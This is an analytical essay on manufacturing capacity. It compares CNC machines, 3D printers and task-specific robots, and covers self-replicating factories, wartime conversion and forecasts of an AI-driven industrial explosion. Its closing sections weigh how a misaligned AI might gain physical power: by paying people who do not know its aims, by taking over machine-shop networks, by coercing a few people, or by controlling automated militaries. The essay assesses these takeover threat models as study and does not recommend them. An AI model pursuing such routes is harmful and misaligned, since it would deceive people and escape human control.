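| Metal bar, metal powder and plastic | Smelts, refines and rolls metal, or makes plastic from chemicals | Spare parts for the plant |

A designer can sometimes avoid one of these products. A plain bronze bush, which any lathe can make, can replace a ball bearing on a slow shaft, though with more friction. A modern processor has no similar substitute.

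### Sorting a robot arm into parts

A small industrial robot arm contains a mixture of both types of component. It usually has six joints. Each joint needs a motor, bearings, an encoder and a reducer, which is a compact gearbox. A well-equipped machine shop would probably divide the work like this:

| Part of the arm | Made, bought or assembled | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Base, links, joint housings and covers | Made | They are ordinary aluminium and plastic shapes |
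| Shafts and the mounting plate for the gripper | Made | They need only turning and milling |
| Reducers | Usually bought | Accurate ones need specialised gear-making machines |
| Motors and brakes | Bought | They contain magnets and copper windings |
| Bearings and encoders | Bought | They need extreme precision, and encoders also contain electronics |
| Controller, motor drives and cables | Bought | They contain chips, other electronics and insulated wire |
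| Complete joints and wiring | Assembled | Somebody has to fit and adjust the parts |

The shop could try to make its own reducers. A reducer with a ratio of 100 to 1 slows a motor from 3,000 revolutions a minute to 30 and greatly increases the turning force. But any looseness in the gears causes a position error that grows with distance along the arm. If the base joint has one-sixtieth of a degree of play, the tip of a 700 mm arm can move by about 0.2 mm. Makers of small robot arms often claim that theirs return to the same position within 0.02 mm. An arm with homemade gears might work, but it would probably be much less accurate.

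Mills and printers don't assemble the parts they make. To build a robot arm, someone has to press the bearings in squarely, adjust the gears so they turn freely without play, thread the cables through the joints and seal in the grease. They then measure how the finished arm moves and correct its software for small errors. One skilled person at a bench can do this for a single arm with fairly little equipment. Automating it is much harder, as General Motors found at Saginaw.

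### The break-even quantity

A flexible machine may be able to make a part and still be a poor way to make 50,000 of them. For example, a shop could make a plastic housing by milling it from a solid block or by injecting melted plastic into a steel mould. The mould costs a lot up front, but each part is then very cheap.

Let F be the cost of the dedicated tooling, a the cost of each part on a flexible machine, and b the cost of each part with the tooling. Making Q parts costs aQ on the flexible machine and F + bQ with the tooling. The two costs are equal when:

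Q = F / (a − b)

As an illustration, suppose the mould costs $20,000, a machined housing costs $42 and a moulded one costs $2. The break-even quantity is 20,000 / 40, or 500 housings:

| Housings | Cost of machining | Cost of moulding |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $2,100 | $20,100 |
| 500 | $21,000 | $21,000 |
| 50,000 | $2,100,000 | $120,000 |

The number of parts that can be made economically depends on the part and the process. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* compares casting aluminium in plaster moulds, which the caster breaks to get the part out, with casting it in permanent metal dies. Plaster is the economical choice up to about 1,000 parts, or 2,000 if they are especially complex.

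If AI made machining much cheaper, flexible machines would not necessarily be the cheaper choice at larger quantities, because shops also use machining to make moulds, so F would fall along with a. If both halved in this example, the break-even quantity would hardly change, at 10,000 / 19, or about 526.

Printing has a similar limit. Additive Manufacturing Media's *Why Does My 3D-Printed Part Cost So Much?* explains that the cost of each printed part stays flat however many a company makes, as long as it fills the printer efficiently. The article describes one job that required buying $5,000 worth of powder to print $200 worth of test bars, because a few of the bars stood upright and the powder had to reach their tops.

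The author's metal builds took between 17 and 100 hours. At those speeds, a printer running 80 per cent of the time would complete between 70 and 410 builds a year. A build can hold many small parts, but a company that needed millions would have to buy more printers, which several years ago cost about $1 million each, including the supporting equipment.

### Making the tools of mass production

Flexible machines can overcome the quantity limit by making the tooling. To make the mould for the housing, a shop mills the shape into two blocks of steel, slightly oversized because plastic shrinks as it cools. Spark erosion cuts any corners too sharp for a round cutter. The shop also drills channels for cooling water and fits pins to push out the finished part. An injection press then closes the mould, fills it and opens it again, often in less than a minute.

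If a mould for a housing takes 200 hours to machine and a single housing takes 20 minutes, the shop could machine 600 housings in the time it takes to make the mould. A hardened steel mould, however, can make hundreds of thousands. The same machines can also make stamping dies, assembly fixtures and gauges.

3D printing has become commonplace for products including casting moulds, according to *How AI and robotics will manufacture our industrial future* by Smith-Eppsteiner and Braun. They also mention a company that uses AI to help design and make tools and dies. They work for a firm that invests in manufacturing technology, so they have a reason to be optimistic.

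The shop gives up some flexibility when it makes a mould, because the mould produces only one shape and a design change may mean recutting the mould or starting again. Moulding also requires a press and a supply of plastic.

Making the mould also takes time. If it takes four weeks, a mill working around the clock could make about 2,000 housings before the first moulded one appeared. A press with a 30-second cycle would then match that total in 17 hours. When parts are urgent, it therefore makes sense to machine or print them until the mould is ready.

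### The RepRap printer

If flexible machines can make parts for other machines, they might be able to copy themselves. Closure is the share of its own parts that a production system can make. The best-known experiment is RepRap, a small printer that works in plastic, whose designers at the University of Bath wanted it to print its own parts.

Sells (2009), in *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, describes using a 3D printer to print a set of its own parts, then assembling them with other components into a working copy. The copy then printed one of its own parts. Sells calculated that the original printer had made 48 per cent of the copy.

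That figure is a count of parts, so a small plastic bracket counts as much as a motor. It also leaves out fasteners such as nuts and bolts. If a printer had 100 fasteners and 100 other parts, and 48 of those other parts were printed, including the fasteners would cut the printed share from 48 to 24 per cent.

Sells expected the share to reach 67 per cent with changes to the design, and 94 per cent with new tool heads for resin, a conductive alloy and flexible plastic. The parts the printer still couldn't make would include the motors that move it, the heating element that melts the plastic, and some of the electronics. The RepRap project later gave a figure of 70 per cent and planned for printers to make their own circuitry, but not the chips.

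Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011), in *RepRap*, estimate that there were about 4,500 RepRaps after two and a half years. But Hackaday's *Getting It Right By Getting It Wrong* (2016) reports that only a tiny fraction of owners print other printers, because a mass-produced one costs much less. Copying may have been more common in the early years, when fewer printers were on sale.

### NASA's self-replicating factory

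In 1980, a NASA study team designed a 100-tonne "seed" factory that would land on the Moon and make 100 tonnes of its own components a year. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) divides closure, or self-sufficiency, into matter, energy and information. A factory that made all its own parts would still lack full closure if it relied on outside power or on people directing it from Earth.

The factory would also have to make enough of every part, quickly enough. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* estimates that the factory would contain about a million parts. To copy itself in a year, it would need to make and install a part about every 32 seconds, day and night.

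Adding a machine to make a missing part can create a need for more parts. Suppose the original factory has N kinds of part, and making each kind requires machinery that adds m new kinds on average. The new kinds then need machinery of their own, and so on. If m is less than 1, the total is:

N + Nm + Nm² + … = N / (1 − m)

Starting with 1,000 kinds of part, the factory would end up with 2,000 if m is 0.5 and 10,000 if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the list of parts never ends. Human industry as a whole already makes all its own machines, so full closure is possible at that scale, but the NASA team didn't know how small a self-sufficient group of machines could be.

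The team's calculations mainly concerned chemical elements. Let O be an element's share of the finished product, I its share of the lunar soil, and E the fraction that processing recovers. To obtain enough of the element for 1 kg of product, the factory has to process R kg of soil:

R = O / (E I)

The team's calculations assume soil that contains 6.8 per cent aluminium and 14.4 parts per million copper, with E at 0.93. For each kilogram of a machine that is 10 per cent aluminium, the factory needs about 1.6 kg of soil to supply the aluminium. If the machine is also 1 per cent copper, the factory needs about 750 kg of soil per kilogram of machine to supply the copper.

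A factory that processed only 14 kg of soil per kilogram of machine would get all the aluminium it needed but only about 2 per cent of the copper. The missing copper would make up about 1 per cent of the machine's mass, but the motors wouldn't work without it.

Freitas and Zachary found a similar pattern for three lists of elements. For all three, the factory could reach 90 per cent closure with 2 to 14 kg of soil per kilogram of product. Full closure took 45 kg for a simplified factory containing 18 elements, and 2,984 kg for one with the 84 elements that American industry used.

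A factory with the right elements may still be unable to turn them into parts. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* says that proving it could would have taken tens of thousands of hours of work even for a simple system, so it argues from a general list of bolts, shafts, springs and other common parts instead. It treats electronics separately and allows about 7 tonnes for the equipment to make them. That looks very optimistic for modern chips, since a single advanced lithography machine weighs more than 100 tonnes, though the factory might manage with cruder chips.

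### Why a high share by mass can mislead

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space, which didn't involve self-copying factories, estimated that 90 to 96 per cent closure was possible. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* calls the other 4 to 10 per cent "vitamin parts" and gives microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples. Measuring closure by mass makes sense for a factory on the Moon, where every imported part has to arrive by rocket, but on Earth it matters more whether anyone will supply the parts.

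Suppose a factory makes 95 per cent of the mass of each robot arm but has to buy the controller. If it has 100 controllers, it can build only 100 working arms. Raising that share to 99 per cent wouldn't let it build more unless the extra 4 per cent included the controller. The factory would also be vulnerable if only a few companies supplied controllers.

But vitamin parts are light, so they are easy to stockpile. The bought-in 5 per cent for 1,000 arms would weigh only 2 tonnes, which a single lorry could carry. A factory with enough money and advance notice could therefore keep producing for some time after its suppliers cut it off.

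### American car plants in the Second World War

The United States converted much of its car industry to military production in the early 1940s, before machine tools were computer-controlled. Wanek writes in *Arsenal in Transition* (2026) that no American carmaker was producing military equipment before 1939, and that planners wrongly believed civilian factories could adapt easily.

William Knudsen, who left the presidency of General Motors to help run the government's production effort, expected to need 18 months to get the tools in place and another 18 to reach peak production, according to USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*. Counting from mid-1940, when Roosevelt brought industrialists like Knudsen into government, that would put the peak in mid-1943. Wanek reports that output grew modestly in early 1942 and rapidly by the end of that year, and that industry had largely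 overcome its conversion problems by 1944.

After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US government made carmakers responsible for 75 per cent of aircraft engines and nearly 80 per cent of tanks and tank parts, according to WardsAuto's *Victory Garden*. How much of their old capacity they could use depended on the product. Most trucks and jeeps came from converted plants, while tanks and aircraft required existing factories and new government-funded ones. Some products, such as munitions, needed entirely new plants.

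Existing machines could do a lot of military work, but military parts often took longer to make. Geschelin's *Conversion for War* describes carmakers converting their plants with virtually no new machine tools. A connecting rod for the Allison aircraft engine needed 93 operations, compared with 25 for a Cadillac car engine. If each operation took the same time, the same machines would make about a quarter as many Allison rods as Cadillac rods. The difference was smaller for crankshafts, which needed 80 operations instead of 62.

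Ford's Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan depended much more on new construction. Michiganology's *Arsenal of Democracy* reports that building work ran from April 1941 to September 1942, and that the plant had made 8,685 B-24 bombers by the end of June 1945. That is an average of about 260 a month after completion. Ford's *We Played a Major Role in the "Arsenal of Democracy"* says production had reached 540 a month by the end of the war, so the plant took a long time to reach full speed.

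Willow Run employed nearly 50,000 people at its peak, and each bomber had more than a million parts. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* describes constant training for new workers and repeated government changes to the bomber's design, each of which required slow, expensive updates to the assembly line. Ford contributed its experience of mass production, but most of the plant's capacity came from a new building, new tooling and newly trained workers.

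A modern CNC plant could make some of these changes by loading new programs, but it would still have to retool and train its workers.

### 3D printing in the COVID-19 pandemic

In early 2020, owners of 3D printers switched products within weeks because hospitals were running out of protective equipment. America Makes' *Assessing the Role of Additive Manufacturing* (2021), a report for the US Food and Drug Administration, estimates how much they printed in the United States between 15 February and 15 July:

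| Printed item | Estimated number | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Face-shield parts | 38.3 million | 71% |
| Nasal test swabs | 12.4 million | 23% |
| Ear savers, which hold mask straps off the ears | 2.6 million | 5% |
| Mask parts | 242,000 | 0.5% |
| Ventilator parts | 116,000 | 0.2% |

These estimates are rough because the data are incomplete. They total about 54 million items from more than 33,000 printers, or about 11 items per printer per day. Nearly all the items were small and simple.

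The printing needed no new moulds, and most of the printers already existed, but people still had to do a lot of new work. One company organised more than 5,000 volunteers with over 14,000 printers. Designers had to create new products, and some early designs were unusable, so government agencies directed producers to a design library run by the National Institutes of Health. About a quarter of the producers in the survey used it, and slightly more used their own designs. Hospitals were also reluctant to use equipment without the usual certification.

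Printers couldn't supply everything the products needed. A business in Haverhill, Massachusetts, had plastic but no elastic, weather stripping or filters for its first six days of making masks. When donations of the missing materials arrived, it began to run out of plastic. A robotics teacher in Ohio queued for two hours for printer filament and could buy only two spools.

Several companies switched from printing to injection moulding when they needed to make more. Honda began printing face-shield frames at five factories in March, but its engineers concluded that the printers couldn't make enough. Eaton, which makes power equipment, made the same change. ZVerse, a 3D printing company, printed its first few orders, each for a few thousand items, and switched as demand grew. America Makes reports that manufacturers generally switched within a couple of months. Its estimates cover only the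 printed items, not the moulded ones.

Honda switched to making face shields much faster than wartime factories switched to making bombers, but a face shield is a far simpler product. It needs only a small mould, and Honda already had its own injection moulding equipment.

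## Whether flexible machines matter more to an AI than task-specific robots

An AI system trying to get things done in the physical world could use CNC machines and industrial printers, which make parts for many purposes, or task-specific robots. Here, task-specific robots means robots or automated machines built or tooled for one kind of work, such as spot welding or sorting parcels. Which would help it more depends mostly on how soon it needs results and whether people will work for it. Honda faced a narrower version of this choice when hospitals needed face shields. It could start printing them quickly, but its moulding machines were better at making large numbers.

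### What each kind of machine offers

The owner of a flexible machine doesn't have to know in advance what it will make. An AI with access to a thousand mills could make pump parts this month and robot parts the next, whereas a thousand parcel sorters can only sort parcels. Machine tools also make parts for other machines, including more machine tools. Palladium's *How State Capacity Drives Industrialization* (2020) calls them the "tools that make the tools". It describes how the South Korean state encouraged Hyundai to start building them and the country's machine tool output eventually passed the United States'. An AI can also buy parts made on these machines through a website, although people in the machine shops still do much of the work.

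An AI can use a task-specific robot immediately. A parcel sorter can already move parcels, but a mill can only make parts, which somebody then has to assemble into a product and test. If the first design fails, the AI has to order new parts and wait again. A machine built for one job is also usually faster and cheaper per item.

The distinction between flexible machines and task-specific robots isn't sharp. A robot arm can weld cars or pack boxes if someone changes its tool and fixtures, while some CNC machines spend years making the same engine part. Ristuccia and Tooze (2013), in *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom*, found that Germany and the United States used similar types of machine tool between 1929 and 1944, in different ratios, although historians have often contrasted American mass production with flexible European workshops. Their earlier paper, *The Cutting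 Edge of Modernity* (2003), reports that Germany was also moving towards mass production but invested less in some key classes of machine. Both countries needed a mixture of flexible and specialised machines, and an AI probably would too.

### Drexler's chain of simple machines

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* that a factory full of humanoid robots is an unrealistic picture of advanced manufacturing. Mass production already relies on simpler machines. He explains their advantage with an imaginary product that takes 1,000 motions to make.

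Suppose a product takes 1,000 motions to make, and a general-purpose robot takes one second per motion. The robot finishes a product every 1,000 seconds, so 1,000 robots working in parallel average one per second. A chain of 1,000 simple devices, each of which makes one motion and passes the product along, also finishes one per second once the chain is full. Drexler then supposes that each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast. The chain then makes ten times as many products for a hundredth of the cost, or 1,000 times as many per dollar.

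The example leaves out the work of designing and building the devices, which Drexler expects AI to make much cheaper. He writes that CNC machines and 3D printers can make "unique parts for unique machines with minimal labor" if someone programs them in detail and the design suits the process. Drexler is therefore comparing specialised machines with general-purpose robots, and he relies on flexible machine tools to make the specialised machines.

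"Minimal labor" looks optimistic for now. If each of the 1,000 devices needed five machined parts of its own design, the chain would need 5,000 different parts. If each part took an hour to set up and ten minutes to cut, ten mills running ten hours a day would take about 58 days. Setup alone would require 5,000 hours of labor, before finishing and assembly. Standard components would greatly reduce that time, and a company that wanted millions of products would still consider the work worthwhile.

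Drexler calls assembling such machines one of the hardest tasks to automate and one of the least important, because it happens rarely. That makes sense for a company that can hire fitters for a few months, but an AI with nobody to do the assembly would never get the chain running.

### Why the two need each other

A machine tool needs something to load it, and a robot needs parts. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate how long people will remain necessary for this kind of work. Cotra works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Lee writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*.

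Lee expects robots and people to remain complements for a long time. A simple robot bolted to the floor might do 90 per cent of a task if a person sets a box of parts beside it. A humanoid could also carry the box, but it costs more and breaks more easily, so the factory buys the simple robot and keeps the person. Cotra agrees that specialised robots may take over much of the work, but expects general-purpose robots to handle the varied tasks that remain.

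Neither of them discusses machine tools at any length, but Lee's example fits a machine shop well. Suppose a shop has ten mills and each handling robot can look after two. A fifth robot lets the last two mills run, but a sixth adds nothing until the shop buys another mill. The shop would need that sixth robot to run the new mill. Whether an AI should want more machines or more robots therefore depends on which it is short of.

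### AI-directed human labour

Human workers could make up for a shortage of robots for some time. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect AI to raise physical production in stages, first by directing human workers, then by running factories staffed by robots, and perhaps eventually by using nanotechnology. They call the piece a rough research note and express limited confidence in its methods.

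In the AI-directed stage, a worker might wear a phone with a camera and microphone while an AI watches and gives advice. The AI would also use the recordings to improve whole factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the total gain like this:

| Source of the gain | Increase in physical output |
|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 times |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 times |
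| More manual workers | about 2 times |
| Total | about 10 times |

*The Industrial Explosion* bases its figure for workers on studies in which the best people in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average, and its figure for organisations on top firms that are about three times as productive as average ones. The extra workers are people whose office jobs AI has taken over. The forum version of the paper suggests that the whole tenfold gain could come within a few years.

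Davidson and Hadshar write about the physical economy as a whole, so applying their estimate to machine shops is an inference. Having an AI instruct workers suits machine shops in one respect, because skilled machinists are scarce and take years to train. A beginner with an earpiece could probably learn to clamp a block or measure a tool much sooner, though how a properly tightened vice should feel would be harder to explain.

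The full tenfold gain would be difficult to reach with today's machines. Monitoring data put average utilisation at about 26 per cent, so running every machine all the time would raise output by a factor of 3.9 at most. Reaching tenfold would then require 2.6 times as many machines, or cutting 2.6 times as fast. Part of top firms' advantage may also come from better equipment, which advice alone can't supply.

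### How much labour better programming saves

AI is already good at some of the programming, so a labour account can show how much that alone would achieve. Let s be the share of the human hours on a job that go into programming. If AI removes all of those hours and nothing else changes, output per worker rises by a factor of:

1 / (1 − s)

If programming takes, for illustration, 20 per cent of the hours, automating it raises output per worker at most 1.25 times, because the other 80 per cent of the hours remain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment by occupation for American machine shops, but job titles wouldn't reveal programming's actual share of the hours, because in small shops the person who writes the program often sets up the machine too.

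The share also varies with the size of the order. The next table assumes an hour of programming, an hour of setup, two minutes to load each bracket and 15 minutes to finish and inspect it. These times are illustrative too:

| Brackets in the order | Programming's share of human time | Human time without programming | Rise in output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 77 min | 1.78 times |
| 10 | 21% | 230 min | 1.26 times |
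| 100 | 3% | 1,760 min | 1.03 times |

Automatic programming would help most with one-off parts, which are also what flexible machines are most useful for. But even for one-off parts, it wouldn't double what each worker can make. For an order of 100 parts, almost all the work is loading, finishing and inspection.

The same account gives a way to test Forethought's estimate. Davidson and Hadshar's factors, excluding the one for extra workers, imply that each worker produces six times as much. If programming is 20 per cent of the hours and AI removes it, people would still have to do everything else 4.8 times as fast. Better fixtures, fewer mistakes and grouping similar jobs could provide some of that speedup. The rest would probably require robots to do the handling.

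### Growth once robots do the physical work

Davidson and Hadshar use two rough methods to estimate how quickly an automated industry could double in size. One starts from American manufacturing, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note gives both figures in billions, presumably by mistake.) If all that output were new factories and machines, the capital stock would double in about two years (5.4 / 2.6). They then shorten this to a year or less, mainly because AI could manage the factories better.

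Their other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that works three times as many hours as an employee earning $40,000 a year, and twice as productively, would earn $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories would lengthen this to one or two years, and cheap AI labour would shorten it again to about a year. The main text gives about one year, but the appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years" for the real world. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar calculation for a robot that earns $250,000 a year and also estimates a doubling time in months.

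Both methods treat money as if it could be turned directly into machines. For example, the $2.6 trillion includes the output of food factories, even though food can't be used to build robots.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), an article for AI Frontiers, avoids much of this problem. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, starts from official tables of what 402 American industries buy from one another and what equipment they use. He then calculates the fastest such an economy could grow if it put all its output into expansion. He assumes no new technology except artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.

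He finds that output could double roughly every year, or every 20 months if people consumed half of it. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, from the longer series behind the article, gives a growth rate g of 0.59 a year after allowing for robots, construction delays and more expensive mining. The doubling time is then:

ln 2 / g = 0.69 / 0.59 ≈ 1.2 years

*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* lowers this to between four and eight months if the factories also change their methods to suit robots.

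Binder writes that today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery for such rapid growth, and that the machine tools needed to build more robots are "in short supply". He means short compared with the demand that AGI would create, which is consistent with the evidence that German machine tool builders have idle capacity.

*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* models industrial growth sector by sector. Machinery output doubles within months, while energy takes about 4.3 years to double, or 2.4 if all equipment runs around the clock. Converting existing buildings and machines to new uses saves a few months at most, because most are either busy or things like houses. This suggests that running machine tools for longer hours would matter more than converting them. But the model already lets machine shops supply new customers, so its estimate of the time saved by conversion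 may understate the benefit of flexibility.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that growth depends on the tasks AI can't do. The economists Jones and Tonetti model production as a set of essential tasks with "weak links", so total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is unlimited. Binder replies that if people had to do only one task in 20, production could still grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This reply uses the same labour account as before, with the automated share, s, at 0.95 instead of 0.2. Both sides can accept the formula and still disagree about how large the automated share will be, and how soon.

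Binder's reply also assumes that the freed workers can move to the tasks that remain. Lee doubts this, because the last 1 per cent of the work is spread around the world. If a mine in Chile needs somebody for an hour a day, that person has to be in Chile. The same would be true of 100,000 machine shops that each needed one fitter. An AI could reduce the problem by moving production to a few large sites, but that would take time and be easier for others to notice.

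Lee objects more broadly that physical technology spreads slowly even when it works. Six years after he wrote about Starship's delivery robots, they were still not everywhere, although he thinks the hardware needed no major breakthrough. He suspects that reliability, repair costs and thin profit margins slowed their spread. Machine shops may be slow to adopt new technology for similar reasons. In CUNY's *Silicon Valley Sees America's Factories as AI's Next Proving Ground* (2026), Brett Conner of the Society of Manufacturing Engineers says that small and medium-sized manufacturers "are always lagging" in adopting technology.

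Binder accepts that adoption would take time but argues that a few years' delay wouldn't prevent rapid growth. He also expects AI workers to spread faster than earlier machines, because they would arrive more like skilled employees. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) similarly finds that delays of a few years in building up the AI workforce reduce predicted growth only slightly. These replies are persuasive about the long run, but a delay of a few years would still matter to an AI that needs a working factory next year.

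Lee and Binder also disagree about the robots themselves. Lee doubts that humanoids are close to matching the ability or durability of human hands. Binder thinks control has been the main obstacle. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, which shows that fairly crude hardware can do skilled work with a capable operator. But those operators worked slowly and at great expense, on jobs too dangerous to do by hand. A machine shop would need robots that could deburr parts cheaply for months without breaking down.

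Lee adds that AI might lack knowledge nobody has written down, such as the settings that keep a particular machine working. Cotra expects companies to train AI on tasks that require this knowledge because it would be profitable, and expects future systems to learn the rest by trial and error. Trial and error costs little if a failure wastes an aluminium block, but it could be very slow if each failure breaks a spindle.

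Chips could be another bottleneck. When a commenter on the first part of Binder's series raised this, Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital the economy would need, but that he hadn't investigated in detail. Another commenter suggested that only the most advanced chips might be hard to scale up. Machine tool controllers can probably use older chips, so a shortage would be more likely to limit the AI than the machine tools.

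### An AI that pays people

The same machines are worth very different amounts to an AI depending on what help it has. This table shows what would probably run short first:

| The AI's situation | Over days | Over years |
|---|---|---|
| It pays people | Machinists with free time, and delivery | Skilled labour, then specialised components |
| It commands machines without willing people | Blocks and cutters that someone has already loaded | People to supply and repair the machines |
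| It has capable handling robots | Robots on site | Machine tools, then electricity and specialised components |

An AI with money could begin at once by ordering prototypes and hiring people to assemble them, then switch to moulds or dedicated machines when it needed large numbers. Renting 10,000 CNC machines with their operators for 2,000 hours each in a year, at $100 an hour, would cost $2 billion and take up 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of the world's machines, if there are between three and six million. A large company could afford this, though finding enough shops with time to spare would be harder.

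Flexible machines are most useful here, because people do everything the machines can't. Over several years, the AI could also pay to train more machinists, and its instructions could make beginners useful sooner. But workers can leave, suppliers can refuse orders and a court can freeze a bank account. The AI would keep its workers only while they were willing to work for it or didn't know what it was trying to do.

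### An AI that commands machines without willing people

If an AI instead took control of a machine shop's network and the staff wouldn't help, even a well-stocked machining cell would soon use up the blocks of material already loaded. Nobody would assemble the finished parts, and anyone in the building could switch off the power.

Task-specific robots are more useful at first, because some of them can have an effect without making anything. A driverless truck can keep driving until it needs fuel, charging or repair, and a warehouse robot can keep moving stock. An AI that controlled a working fleet could do more in a day than one that controlled far more valuable machine tools. The fleet's advantage would fade within days or weeks as batteries ran down and vehicles broke.

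Neither kind of machine would be much use over a period of years without people. Cotra guesses that the world's AI systems currently depend on the work of tens of millions of people. She thinks it matters a great deal whether that number falls to a million, 10,000 or 1,000, because an AI might find a few hundred or a few thousand people it could coerce or persuade. Machine tools with large stores of blocks and cutters would help reduce that number, as would robots that could load the machines.

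### An AI with capable handling robots

If robots could load machines, change fixtures, finish parts and assemble products, they and the flexible machines would support each other. In the first few days, the AI would be limited mainly by how many robots were already in the right buildings, since a robot in a warehouse can't load a mill in another city.

That shortage might not last long. The United States has perhaps 700,000 CNC machines, and if each robot could look after two, 350,000 robots could run them all. Allowing for finishing and assembly might raise that number several times, but it would still be small compared with the 20 million robots that Binder's model reaches in about its fourth year. The number of machines would then become the limit, and later the supply of electricity and components such as controllers and bearings.

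Controlling the existing machine tools could save an AI several years in this case. If it began with a fraction f of today's stock and could double it every T years, it would match the whole stock after:

t = T log₂(1 / f)

Starting with 1 per cent takes 6.6 doublings, or 6.6 years at one doubling a year and 3.3 years at two. Flexible machines would matter most at the beginning, when the AI needed many kinds of part in small numbers. Once it wanted millions of identical robots, Drexler's argument would apply, and the AI would do better to use its mills to build specialised production lines.

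### What this implies for decisive power

Several writers argue that industrial growth could give an AI, or whoever controls it, enough power to defeat everyone else. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could do this if they outnumbered people and controlled more resources. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production, including weapons production. Davidson and Hadshar expect many routes to an AI takeover to involve control of new physical infrastructure.

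These arguments mostly concern a world that already has capable handling robots and several years to build more. They give little support to the idea that an AI could gain decisive power by breaking into today's machine tools. In Binder's own model, doubling energy output takes more than two years even with equipment running around the clock, and rivals would probably notice the new power stations and factories. That might not be enough to stop the construction, especially if each country feared falling behind.

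A country can also lead in output without leading in technology. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, suggest that twice a rival's gross domestic product (GDP) could mean 30 years of technological advantage. The figure may come from ordinary growth, since an economy growing by 2.3 per cent a year doubles in about 30 years. But a country that doubled its output by copying existing factories would have twice as many of today's machines, without the inventions that normally arrive over 30 years.

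Cotra thinks superintelligent systems might direct people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny self-replicating machines based partly on biology. If that worked, neither machine tools nor robots would matter for long. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people who make such forecasts rarely work out how hard a particular technology would be to build. It proposes choosing one technology, stating what the AI can do, and estimating the time and resources needed. Someone could do the same for a machine shop that runs and repairs itself for a year without people, which would be much easier to define than nanotechnology.

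An AI might also not need to build its own industry. Cotra describes a later stage at which every country relies on a fully automated military, and says it would then be "trivial" for AI systems to take over. People would already have paid for the robots and built them with the world's machine tools, so an AI willing to wait could gain more by controlling the finished robots than by controlling the machines that made their parts.
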